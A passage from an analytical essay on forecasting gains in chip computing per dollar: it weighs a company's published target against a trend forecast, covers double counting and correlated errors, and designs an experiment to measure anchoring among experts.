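| Halve it, then give it a weight of 0.23 | 8.7 times |
| Give it a weight of 0.23 without halving it | 10 times |
| Move halfway to it on the log scale | 15 times |
| Copy it | 30 times |

Raising a forecast from 7.4 to 8.7 times moves it 12% of the way to the published 30 on a log scale. Experts should give this target some weight, but not enough to move their forecasts much further than that.

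The result depends more on the width of the trend forecast than on the company's record. The random walk with K = 0.32 and autocorrelation, which probably describes chips better, has a standard deviation of 1.14. Using it raises the target's weight to 0.57 and the combined forecast to 11 times. Forecasters who are overconfident about the trend will therefore give targets too little weight.

A company's record is usually short, so the correction for past exaggeration is uncertain. If the factor of two comes from only four past targets, its standard error is 1.0 / √4 = 0.5. Including this error lowers the weight to 0.19 and the forecast to 8.5 times. The record should consist of the company's actual misses on targets it announced in advance. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which ranges based on how closely a model fitted past data turned out too narrow.

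The formula reduces the standard deviation to 0.48 however far apart the target and the trend are, so the forecaster should check the gap first. Here the corrected target is 0.7 above the trend on the log scale, and the two errors together have a standard deviation of 1.14, so the gap is unremarkable. A target of 300 times, corrected the same way, would be 2.6 standard deviations from the trend. The company would then probably be measuring something else, and the forecaster should find out what before giving the target any weight.

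### Counting the same number twice

The calculation assumes that the trend forecaster has not already used the target. Suppose they have read it and correctly raised their forecast from 7.4 to 8.7 times. An analyst who doesn't know this then combines that forecast with the target again, which gives 9.7 times with a standard deviation of 0.43. The new forecast is higher and looks more certain, although it contains no new information. If the target entered the forecast five times, perhaps through news articles and analysts' reports, the result would be 11 times with a standard deviation of 0.35.

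O'Hagan similarly warns facilitators that an argument doesn't become twice as strong when two people make it in a discussion. A private first estimate prevents double counting only if the experts haven't seen the target elsewhere, so the facilitator should ask which published numbers they already know. An expert who knows the target can still contribute, but the analyst shouldn't add the target to that expert's forecast a second time. Asking the expert what they would have said without it is unlikely to help, because people are poor at recognising how an anchor influences them.

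The two errors can also be related when nobody has read anyone else's number, for example because the chipmaker based its target on the same past prices. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the target is

weight = (0.55² − 0.55ρ) / (0.55² + 1.0² − 1.1ρ)

The weight on the target falls from 0.23 with no correlation to 0.14 at ρ = 0.3, 0.04 at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 0.55, where the forecaster should ignore the target. Forecasters can rarely measure this correlation, but they can ask how the company arrived at its number. A target based on test results from an unreleased chip deserves more weight than one that extends a public trend.

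### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the effect of targets on chip forecasts by randomly assigning experts to see no target, a low one or a high one. Each expert would then forecast how much more computing a dollar will buy in five years, giving a median and a range. The researchers would compare the typical median in each group, how much the medians vary within each group, and how wide the individual ranges are.

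The earlier invented example had targets of 2 and 20 times and typical answers of 5 and 8 times. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the log scale, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.0² / (ln(8/5))² ≈ 71

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Three groups would need about 213 people.

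With 71 people per group, the experiment is large enough only to compare the low target with the high one. If the typical answer without a target were a factor of 7, it would need about 139 people per group to show that the low target reduced estimates, and about 880 to show that the high target raised them. At its current size, it would also reliably detect a fall in the spread of estimates only if that fall were 28% or more.

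Asking everyone for a first estimate would reduce these numbers. *Good news about good news* reports a survey of 2,001 Americans that used this "ask-tell" design. The researchers asked everyone factual questions about climate change, including one on the cost of solar energy, then gave the correct answers to a randomly chosen group. If the chip experts' first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first would cut the number of people needed per group from 71 to about 26. However, this design would measure a target's effect on existing forecasts, which could be smaller than its effect on people who have not yet made one, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to.

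The targets used in the experiment need to be believable without deceiving anyone. Experts should ignore a number if they learn that the researchers picked it at random, and inventing a company target would be lying. One solution is to collect real targets from several companies and tell the experts that they will see one, chosen at random. The experiment should also start soon after the companies publish their targets, before most experts have read them all.

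To find out whether targets make forecasts better or worse, the researchers would have to wait for the actual prices and score the forecasts against them. Experts should forecast several prices at several dates, with a new random assignment for each question, because on a single question one unexpected shortage could make whichever group had the lower target look more accurate. The researchers could then compare the groups on the interval score and on the error of each group's average forecast. Jiang and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering an elicitation publicly in advance. Doing so here would stop the researchers from choosing the scoring rule after seeing the prices.

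### Are there enough experts?

Researchers have generally considered experiments like this impractical. O'Hagan explains that they need many real experts and many questions, and that the true values rarely become known. The last problem is smaller for chips. Rental indices appear daily and analysts estimate purchase prices every quarter, so forecasts of prices one year ahead could be checked soon after the year ends.

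Finding 213 chip specialists would be hard. The 16 energy surveys that Nemet and colleagues combined had about 11 experts each, and the larger of the two wind surveys had only 163. Experts on AI in general are easier to find. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. If two-thirds of them took part, each group would have about 75 people. But most of them probably don't follow chip prices closely, and people who know less about a subject may be easier to influence.

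Strict requirements for participants could shrink the pool without improving the forecasts. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which neither publication records nor years of experience predicted experts' accuracy well. Researchers could therefore include chip buyers, cloud company staff and industry analysts as well as engineers, but should leave out employees of the companies that set the targets. About 78 such people, less than half the number in the 2015 wind survey, would be enough to compare the low and high targets with the ask-tell design.
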